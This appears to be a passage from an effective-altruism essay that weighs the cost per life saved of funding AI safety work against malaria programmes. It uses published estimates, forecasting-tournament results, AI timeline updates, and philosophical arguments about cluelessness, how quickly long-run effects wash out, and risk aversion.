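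Comparing this with donations also requires an estimate of what a career costs. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses an average of $6 million. At that cost, a career must avert about 0.18 microdooms to match malaria programmes. It would easily exceed that threshold on the post's assumptions but fall short on the more pessimistic one.

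Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that AI safety work saves a present life for between $16 and $12,000. Their calculation has five main inputs:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, which averages about 5% across their two methods.
2. The share of catastrophes that doubling all safety work would avert. They use an average of 3%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%.
3. The number of researchers when dangerous systems arrive, on average 500. Under logarithmic returns, the next researcher does about 1.4 times as much as the average of the 500 who would double the field.
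4. The number of people who eventually join because of one recruit, which averages 2.3 including the recruit.
5. The cost of a career, $6 million.

Multiplying the averages gives about 10 microdooms per recruit. With 9 billion people at stake, as the paper assumes, the cost is about $63 per life saved.

The field is already larger than the third input assumes. If 5,000 people were working on the problem when dangerous systems arrived, the cost would be about $630 per life. The model also counts the extra recruits' work but leaves out the cost of their careers. Including it would raise the cost per life to about $1,500, which is still less than that of malaria programmes. But if doubling the work averted only 0.1% of catastrophes, the cost per life would be about $44,000.

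The researchers had no obvious reason to favour AI safety. They are associated with research on foods that people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun, and their paper argues that this work is more cost-effective than AI safety. However, their AI figures are sensitive to how they build the model. When they revised an earlier version for *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), partly by dropping one method of calculation, their estimate of AI safety's cost-effectiveness about doubled and became much more uncertain.

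The most recent of the three estimates comes from a calculator that a university student published in April 2026. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, Hazem (2026) considers someone who graduates in 2029 and works on AI safety until about 2033, when Hazem assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly everything people can, will arrive. Hazem values this career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. To match it, the graduate would have to donate about $5.1 million a year.

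Those totals do not apply to a donor who cares only about people alive today, because the calculator includes about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8.2 billion alive today reduces the $13.6 million to about $1.2 million. The default chance of catastrophe, 0.75%, is also a mistake. Hazem attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members replied that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem does not know where the 0.75% came from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

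The other inputs are still useful for a rough calculation. The graduate adds the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work to a field total of about 15,000 years. Each doubling of that total removes 5% of the risk, and 70% of the graduate's contribution would have happened anyway. Multiplying these inputs gives about half of the post's published total. The table combines them with different probabilities of catastrophe and an assumed cost of $200,000 a year to employ the graduate for 3.6 years.

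| Whose probability | Chance of catastrophe | Present lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with strong forecasting records, in a tournament | 0.38% | 76 | $9,400 |
| Calculator's mistaken default | 0.75% | 151 | $4,800 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 3% | 603 | $1,200 |
| Median AI researcher in a survey | 5% | 1,006 | $720 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | 5,028 | $140 |

The graduate would be less cost-effective than malaria drugs if the forecasters in the top row are right, but more than three times as cost-effective if the experts in the same tournament are right.

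The next table shows where the inputs to each estimate came from.

| Estimate | Data | Forecasts and expert opinion | Chosen or borrowed by the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Population, ages, life expectancy | None | Size of the risk; how much $1 billion a year reduces it |
| *Microdooms* | Population, approximate size of the field, GiveWell's costs | None | Size of the risk; how much more people would reduce it; how unequal their contributions are |
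| Denkenberger and colleagues | GiveWell's costs, for comparison | Part of the basis for the chance of catastrophe | Effect of doubling the work; future size of the field; extra recruits; cost of a career |
| Hazem | Output of Norwegian academics, size of the field, births, GiveWell's costs | Date of AGI; alternative chances of catastrophe | Effect of doubling the work; chance of being replaced; default chance of catastrophe |

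In every row, the author chose or borrowed the figure for how much more work would reduce the risk.

### The average and the next dollar

Several of these estimates are averages, which a donor could mistake for the effect of one more person or dollar. The third model's 286 microdooms is the average for people already in the field, including a few who do most of the good, while the first model's 10 is for the next person to join. The models make different assumptions, but a donor who used 286 to value a new recruit could overestimate that person's effect almost thirtyfold.

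Dividing the field's total effect by its headcount also overstates what the next recruit would achieve, because returns diminish, as a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* points out. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* suggests that removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, and the next $100 billion or more. With 8.2 billion people at stake, that is about $120 per life for the first point and at least $1,200 for the second. If the third point cost $1 trillion, that would be about $12,000 per life, three times as much as malaria drugs. The cost per life for a new donation therefore depends on how much the field has already spent. Spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years, so estimates from a few years ago are too optimistic unless something else has raised the value of the work.

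### Which assumption reverses the ranking

A simple calculation for the next $1 billion shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose AI safety would otherwise receive $10 billion before dangerous systems arrive, about five and a half years of philanthropy at the level expected for 2026. An extra $1 billion is then about 0.14 of a doubling. Suppose also that the chance of extinction from AI is 3%, that each doubling removes 5% of it, and that half of the extra work would have happened anyway:

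3% × 5% × 0.14 × 50% ≈ 0.01 percentage points

That is more than three times the break-even reduction and saves about 850,000 people, at roughly $1,200 each. Its advantage over malaria programmes is a little over twofold when counted in life-years. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Break-even at $4,000 per life |
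|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI | 0.38%: $9,300 per life | 25%: $140 per life | 0.9% |
| Share of the risk that a doubling removes | 0.1%: $59,000 per life | 10%: $590 per life | 1.5% |
| Share of the work that would have happened anyway | 90%: $5,900 per life | 10%: $660 per life | 85% |

A large enough change in any one assumption can reverse the ranking. Because the assumptions are multiplied together, halving the chance of extinction has the same effect as halving the share of that risk the money removes. Halving only one of these leaves AI work ahead, but halving both puts malaria programmes slightly ahead.

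The three assumptions differ in how wrong they could be. AI work is about 15 times as expensive as malaria programmes under the pessimistic value for what a doubling achieves, and about twice as expensive under the lowest forecast of extinction. The assumption about what a doubling achieves also has the least evidence behind it, and is the only one whose value could be negative. A 35% chance that the work does as much harm as it was expected to do good would be enough to cancel AI's advantage in this example.

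AI work can therefore compete with malaria programmes even when only people alive today are counted. Moderate assumptions put it somewhat ahead, but they do not support the very low costs per life saved in some published estimates. If AI work saves two or three times as many lives for the same money, a donor who discounts AI estimates for weak evidence, as Karnofsky proposed, could easily prefer malaria nets.

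### What AI timelines do to a malaria grant

If AGI may arrive within a decade, a malaria grant might be worth less too. A saved child could die in an AI catastrophe, or AI could soon make the world so rich that the child would have been safe without the grant. Hazem's calculator reduces the value of GiveWell donations for both reasons:

| Scenario | Weight | Share of the donation's value that remains |
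|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | About 3% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% |

The weighted total is 74%, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first row, and the 10% in that row is a guess.

The calculator's discount is much too large for a grant made today. Malaria drugs protect a child this season, and nets protect them for the next few years. To make that protection unnecessary, AI would have to eliminate the danger before the child caught malaria, and wealth that arrives in 2033 cannot save someone who died in 2027. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* makes this point and suggests reducing the value of life-saving grants only for the chance of catastrophe. The discount makes more sense for donations planned for the 2030s, since malaria might be gone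 by then. Even so, a contributor to *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people* wants to see legal and social changes before assuming that AI's benefits would reach the poorest people quickly.

The risk of a global catastrophe only modestly reduces the value of saving a child from malaria. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone dies in ten years. A child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years would then lose 50 of them, so the expected value of saving that child falls by about 8%. With a 25% chance, it falls by about 21%. Rethink Priorities' first model applied a 40% discount to every fund outside AI safety, which is hard to justify for malaria programmes that save lives within a few years.

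Short AI timelines reduce the value of programmes much more when their benefits come slowly. Deworming charities, for example, aim partly to raise children's incomes decades later. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* criticised GiveWell's discount rate for future benefits, which was then 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance of major changes in the world. One forecast at the time gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, equivalent to about 3.8% a year. A total discount rate of 7% would cut the value of deworming charities by about 45%, according to the post.

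Tristan Cook, in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, likewise argues that short timelines favour programmes that work quickly. Short timelines also favour giving sooner. A richer world would need less aid, which is one reason Coefficient Giving is spending its health money faster. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, adds that a disaster would leave nobody to help in 2040. Coefficient Giving has also invited proposals for work on what transformative AI means for its global health programmes.

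A good outcome could also make saving a child more valuable. Bostrom calculates that if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If a child saved today had a 10% chance of living in such a world, and otherwise lived 60 years, their life expectancy would be 194 years, making the malaria grant worth about three times as much.

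But the case for AI safety work would gain even more. If averting a catastrophe led to that world, each person alive would gain 1,400 years instead of 40. The break-even reduction for $1 billion would fall about tenfold, from 0.0046 to 0.0004 percentage points. This stronger case depends on medicine that nobody has invented and on the benefits reaching everyone.

People who die before safe AI arrives would also miss the chance of such long lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If safe AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save more people alive today than would die because of it. In Bostrom's simplest model, developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately is better for existing people than never developing it, unless the chance that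 it kills everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that limit would be 33%.

Bostrom finds that if safety improves over time, delaying AI is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. A donor who counts only people alive today therefore has more reason to fund research that makes AI safer without slowing it down than to fund a campaign for a long pause.

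## Whether effects far ahead can be predicted well enough to count

Any estimate of what work on AI risk is worth combines three forecasts: how likely a catastrophe is, how much a particular project would reduce that chance, and how long the benefit would last. Forecasters have worked most on the chance of a catastrophe, and some of their shorter-range predictions can now be checked. Almost nobody has tested forecasts of what a project would achieve. Philosophers have built mathematical models of how long a benefit would last, but nobody has a track record of predicting events centuries ahead.

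Evaluating a malaria grant requires similar forecasts, but much of the evidence comes from death records and trials, and the grant's main benefit arrives within a few years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of expert opinion on these dangers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 169 people took part, including 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who had made unusually accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments.

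Superforecasters and experts first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

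The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts' figure was eight times as high. Months of argument barely changed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little danger of being proved wrong about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

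Neither group was a neutral sample. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

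Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among people used to thinking about probabilities. Even if it is only a thousandth as strong among experts, it could change their estimates a thousandfold, far more than the disagreement between the two groups.

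An hour of discussion can change people's estimates too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The average estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, so its average is weak evidence of what people in general believe, but the change shows how easily a newcomer's estimate can move without any new event.

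### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
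| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes stem from one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

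The errors went in different directions. Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

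The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. The disagreement extends to forecasters outside the tournament. Samotsvety, which also has an excellent record, gave an estimate of 25%, far above either group's.

Testing probabilities this small takes many comparable cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 3% chance. If that is right, there is about a 5% chance that none of them happens. If the real figure is 0.38%, there is a 68% chance that none happens. A hundred comparable cases could therefore distinguish the two estimates fairly well. Human extinction offers at most one case, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

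### The record on AI timelines

Forecast dates for the arrival of powerful AI have generally become earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. In the second survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier, at 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour had moved from 2164 to 2116. The forecasts for these two similar-sounding milestones still differ by 69 years, and wording alone can change an answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless take the general trend seriously because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it.

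Forecasts for the next year or so are easier to score. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human ability in 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group moved its forecast for AGI to a later date, between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

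The forecasts soon reversed direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

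In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That speed-up put the world five months ahead of their original scenario. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down.

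According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz was not, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He thinks AI is slightly less likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Broader panels expect AGI much later. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. But on a nearer-term question, AI was already progressing faster than the panel had predicted. Experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take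 a person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The same panel had earlier given about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who gave 40%, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the rules require the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American judged the problem solved as written, though the proof used an outside force that many mathematicians considered a loophole. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that by November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent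 Alpöge had used AI heavily in a proof without that force. The panel's question may not resolve before late 2028, but progress in mathematics has already been faster than the panel expected.

Forecasters do better with test scores than with AI's effects on the world. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year ahead. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. They also expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. A catastrophe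 would be an effect on the world, so success at predicting test scores is limited evidence that anyone can predict a catastrophe.

The forecasting record gives donors a reason to revise the lowest estimates of AI risk. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When asked to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by then, they more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI, which would raise it from 0.38% to above 1.5%. In the earlier calculation for the next $1 billion of AI safety money, a 1.5% risk lowers the cost per life saved from $9,300 to about $2,300, less than the $4,000 for malaria drugs. This revision assumes that the superforecasters were wrong about when AGI would arrive but right about how dangerous it would be, and events have tested only their forecasts of timing.

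### Learning whether prevention worked

Long lags used to be one of the main objections to work on AI risk, but the objection is weaker now that many forecasters think a catastrophe could come within years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control in 2027. If such forecasts are right, today's donors will soon know whether a catastrophe happened.

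Donors to safety work will still have trouble learning whether their money helped. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that the work has cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% and that it has achieved nothing. If no catastrophe follows, the donor should be only about 51% confident that the work succeeded, because that outcome was 95% likely if it succeeded and 90% likely if it failed. Halving the risk would be a major achievement, but the absence of a catastrophe provides almost no evidence of it. A trial of malaria drugs avoids this problem by comparing thousands of children who received them with thousands who did not.

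Forecasts of catastrophe also provide little evidence about what an intervention would achieve. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters ranked AI as a priority for extra resources, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of eight. Their agreement is some support for funding AI work, but it doesn't include an estimate of what the money would achieve.

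Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how risks would change under different policies. Such questions would be more useful, but the answers can mislead. Suppose forecasters give a 6% chance of catastrophe if governments pass a strict AI law and 4% if they don't. The law could still reduce the risk, because governments might pass it only after serious accidents had shown that AI was more dangerous than people thought. To judge the law, forecasters must compare what would happen with and without it in the same circumstances.

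A funder could apply this to its own grants by asking forecasters to predict a near-term result with and without the money, then choosing at random between similar proposals. A programme that funded some qualified applicants and not others could learn whether its funding brought more people into the field. That would improve the evidence about intermediate steps, but the final step, from more researchers to a lower chance of catastrophe, would still depend on judgement.

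### How quickly an effect washes out

A donor who counts only people alive today has to estimate just the chance of catastrophe and the effect of the work. The much larger figures in the case for putting AI first also depend on the benefit lasting. Todd illustrates them by assuming one generation per century for 100 million years, or a million future generations. An action benefits all of them only if nothing undoes its effect during that time.

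The philosopher Christian Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In his model, a donor makes it slightly more likely that the world will be in some good lasting state, such as having an intelligent civilisation. Each year, an unrelated event has some chance of wiping out the difference the donor made. This can happen in two ways: a civilisation that survived thanks to the donor might perish from another cause, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place.

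If the yearly chance of such an event is *r*, the share of the effect that survives for *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 1% a year, 37% survives for 100 years and 0.004% survives for 1,000. When each year of civilisation is equally valuable, the expected benefit over all future years is:

expected benefit = change in probability × value of one year ÷ *r*

At 1% a year, a permanent future is therefore worth only about 100 years, or one of Todd's million generations.

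This can reverse the comparison with malaria nets. In Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives, while $100 spent on nets saves 0.025. The table keeps their assumptions about population and risk but replaces their million-year future with a yearly chance that something wipes out the effect.

| Yearly chance that the effect is lost | Share left after 100 years | Share left after 1,000 years | Average duration | AI: lives per $100 |
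|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 1 million years | 100 |

AI work and nets do equally well when the yearly chance is about 0.4%. Below that, AI work does better, and halving the chance doubles its advantage. Greaves and MacAskill's result of 100 lives requires a yearly chance of about one in a million.

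Tarsney also considers a future in which humanity spreads through space. The volume it can reach then grows with the cube of time, and the expected benefit is proportional to 1 ÷ *r*⁴, where *r* is the yearly chance that the effect vanishes. Halving *r* makes the benefit 16 times as large, compared with twice as large without expansion. But expansion comes too late to add much if effects vanish quickly. If *r* is 1%, the expected benefit per year peaks after about 300 years, when people would have reached few stars. If *r* is 0.01%, it peaks after about 30,000 years.

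Nobody knows the right value of *r*, the yearly rate at which effects disappear, and averaging over the possibilities favours the far future. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *r* is 1% and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The expected duration is then about 100,000 years, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that under some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny chances of astronomical benefits.

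The value of *r* also differs between projects. Extinction is about as permanent as any outcome, so the benefit of preventing it lasts until some other disaster strikes. A new AI law might last only until the next election, but it could still have a permanent effect if it got humanity through the most dangerous years. The case for funding a law therefore depends on what it would prevent while in force, as well as how long it would last.

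The value of technical work can also depend on later events. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* notes that work on aligning AI is worth much less if a nuclear war soon follows, and much more if aligned AI makes such a war less likely. It finds that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few assumptions about later dangers, population growth and how long the reduction lasts.

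### Forecast error that grows with time

A long-lasting effect can be impossible to foresee. Rethink Priorities has used data to estimate how uncertainty grows as people forecast further ahead. It concludes that a Bayesian, who shrinks unreliable estimates towards a prior as Karnofsky proposed, may give less and less weight to estimates of effects further in the future.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true effects of projects are spread around zero with a variance of 1, and the error variance of a forecast increases by 0.1 for every year ahead. A forecast then deserves a weight of:

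weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × years ahead)

The weights are 50% after 10 years, 9% after 100 and 1% after 1,000. If a project is predicted to produce the same benefit every year for a million years, these weights reduce the total to about 115 years' worth. If the error variance grew with the square of time instead, starting from the same 50% at 10 years, the total would be only about 16 years' worth. The result depends on how the error variance grows over centuries, and nobody has scored forecasts covering that long a period. The tournament's next large batch of answers will arrive in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made.

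Extinction is partly an exception, because a forecaster can be almost certain that if humanity dies out this century, nobody will be alive in the year 3000. If humanity survives, it becomes harder to predict how many people there will be and how good their lives will be the further ahead one looks. A donor who is confident that most of those lives will be worth living can count them without knowing the details. The problem is much harder for a donor who thinks the future could easily contain more suffering than happiness, because it is then unclear whether a longer future is better.

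### When even the direction is unknown

The long-run effects of nearly any action could be larger than the effects people can see. The philosopher James Lenman illustrated this difficulty in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) with an imagined bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seemed obviously right, but its later consequences were terrible, and nobody could have foreseen them.

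In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that many unpredictable effects need not influence a decision. Helping someone cross a road might delay a driver, change when a child is conceived and so lead to a different person being born. That person could become a tyrant, but not helping could just as easily lead to a tyrant's birth. A donor who has no reason to think either outcome more likely can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out.

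Greaves thinks the real problem arises when an action has one predictable effect that seems beneficial in the long run and another that seems harmful, with no obvious way to weigh them. These effects do not cancel out just because the overall result is unclear.

An Economist leader republished by the Hindustan Times argues, for example, that effective altruists probably sped up AI by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. They believed that people who understood AI's dangers should control its development. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, money meant to reduce the danger may have increased it.

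Defenders can reply that others would have built powerful AI anyway, and that it is better to have cautious companies among the leaders. Such companies can fund safety research, show that safeguards are practical and give outsiders access that others might refuse. For example, METR relied on Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast AI is accelerating. The estimate gave the public an important warning, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. But METR also found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace, which is what the critics fear.

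Nobody can observe what would have happened without these companies. Suppose that founding one lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points if its safety practices spread, and raises it by one point if it mainly intensifies the race. The company does good on balance if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its practices spread. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether that chance is 40% or 30%. In expectation, the company would save about 16 million people alive today at 40%, but cause about 8 million deaths at 30%.

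The charge applies more strongly to some AI safety work than to other work. Founding a company that trains leading models could clearly speed up AI development, while testing other companies' models has a weaker link to acceleration. Technical research can fall in between. For example, training models on human feedback helped make them follow instructions, which was useful for safety but also made chatbots much better products. A funder can reduce the danger by preferring work with fewer commercial uses and by considering what would happen if each project succeeded and companies responded by moving faster.

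In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers what to do when evidence does not justify any precise probability. A donor might accept every figure from 30% to 40% in the example above. Under one cautious rule, the donor rejects an option only if some alternative does better on every acceptable figure. This permits both founding the company and refusing to found it. More troublingly, Mogensen argues that the rule might also permit a donor to choose the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, over the Against Malaria Foundation. Once the long-run effects of both are included, it may be impossible to show that malaria nets are better.

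### The long-run effects of saving a child from malaria

A child whose life is saved may later have children, work, pay taxes and take part in politics. Parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer, so saving lives could add fewer people than the number saved, or even reduce the population. Extra people may produce new ideas, but they also use resources and may eat animals from factory farms. Healthier countries may become richer and more stable, and richer countries may build dangerous technologies sooner. Some of these effects could last for generations, and it is unclear whether they are good or bad overall.

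GiveWell's models include some later benefits, such as higher adult incomes, but not consequences over centuries. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a donor values. A donor who cares only about people alive today can ignore most effects that far ahead. The remaining danger for this donor is that a malaria programme might affect the risk of a global catastrophe, but $1 billion spent on it would have to raise the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points to cancel out the 250,000 lives it saves, and there is no obvious reason to expect an effect that large.

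Leaving these effects out is much harder to defend if a donor counts 10¹⁴ future people, because a change in extinction risk of only one in 400 million would matter as much as all 250,000 lives. Nobody could detect such a change or say with confidence which way it would go. Setting it to zero assumes that the possible benefits and harms almost exactly cancel out.

Most of a health programme's long-term effects may plausibly fade within a few generations, as economies recover, populations adjust and governments change. A donor who makes this argument must apply the same test to AI work. The effects of an AI institute, a voluntary safety standard or a lead in one area of research may fade just as quickly. If the donor expects AI work to have lasting effects because it prevents extinction, they also need to ask whether malaria programmes slightly change the chance of extinction.

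Another defence is that AI safety work is meant to improve the long-run outcome, while malaria programmes affect it only as a by-product. A deliberate attempt to reduce a danger is more likely to help than an accidental influence on it, so the long-run effects of AI safety work have a stronger claim to be counted. The founding of AI companies shows that good intentions are not enough, but good intentions are still some reason to expect a benefit when a project has a clear route to reducing the risk and no obvious way of increasing it.

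A donor can also limit both estimates to the same period. The next 50 years include most of the direct benefit of malaria programmes and, if current forecasts are roughly right, most of the danger from AI to people alive today. This leaves out later effects for both causes. A donor who counts the benefits of malaria programmes for one lifetime but those of AI safety work for a million years needs a reason to believe that the AI work's effects will last when the malaria programmes' effects fade. Preventing extinction is such a reason, but passing a law that the next government could repeal is not, unless the law first prevents something irreversible.

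## How much weight a small chance of a vast benefit deserves

Two donors can agree on every forecast and still rank malaria programmes and AI work differently. Suppose a charity can either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble with a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 95% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 50 people on average. Some donors would take it, but others would refuse because 10 people they could have saved would probably die. These donors disagree about decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain.

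A donor can either save 10 people for certain or take a gamble with a chance *p* of saving 1,000. The two options have equal expected value when *p* is 1%. A risk-averse donor needs better odds to choose the gamble. One simple risk-averse rule squares the probability, so the gamble is worth *p*² × 1,000 lives and equals the certain option only when *p* is 10%. At 5%, the gamble is worth 2.5 lives under this rule, so the donor saves the 10 people.

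### Aversion to making no difference

Squaring probabilities has little effect on the weight of likely outcomes (90% becomes 81%) but nearly eliminates the weight of unlikely ones. Averting one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, saves 8,200 lives in expectation. The table values this under several rules, each of which raises probabilities to a different power.

| Power | Chance of saving 1,000 that matches 10 certain lives | Value of averting one microdoom |
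|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 1% | 8,200 lives |
| 1.31 | 3% | About 110 lives |
| 1.54 | 5% | About 5 lives |
| 2 | 10% | 0.008 lives |

If AI work costs $33 million per microdoom, it saves as many lives per dollar in expectation as malaria programmes do, but only the malaria result is close to certain. A donor who required a 3% chance rather than 1% to accept the opening gamble would value the malaria programmes about 75 times as highly as the AI work.

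These figures assume that donors care about the difference their own money makes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, says that people who want to be sure of making a difference should not work on preventing extinction, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of determining whether humanity dies out early. But Greaves adds that people don't normally mean this by risk aversion. A donor can instead be averse to bad outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them.

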